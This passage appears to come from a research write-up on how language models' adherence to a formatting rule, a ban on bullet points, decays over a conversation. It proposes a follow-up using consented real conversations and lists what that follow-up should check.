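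Real users also complain, repeat a rule, drop it or leave, and they are more likely to do so after the model has broken the rule. The model writes its own replies, some with bullet points. Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the measured decay rates apply to natural sessions. *SEQUOR* is closer to natural sessions because its constraints come from real chats, but its users are simulated.

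A follow-up could use recorded conversations whose owners have agreed to it. The experimenter picks a message that invites a list and makes two copies of the conversation up to that point. One copy has the ban near the start, and the other has it just before the message. The original replies may contain bullet points, which would break the ban only in the copy where it comes first. A second pair of copies should therefore let the model write all its replies again. The follow-up should check the following:

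- Whether the difference between early and late has the same sign as in the scripted experiment, and whether its size falls within the scripted interval.
- Whether the difference remains when the model writes its own replies.
- How often users repeated, changed or withdrew a formatting rule in the original conversations. Those conversations need a separate analysis, because a change of mind can look like a lapse.
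- Whether a few people account for the result. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* resampled whole participants, because each had contributed several conversations, and repeated its analysis with one conversation per person.
- How often real requests invite a list at all. If one in ten does and the others are unaffected, a loss of 10 points on those requests is a loss of one point overall.
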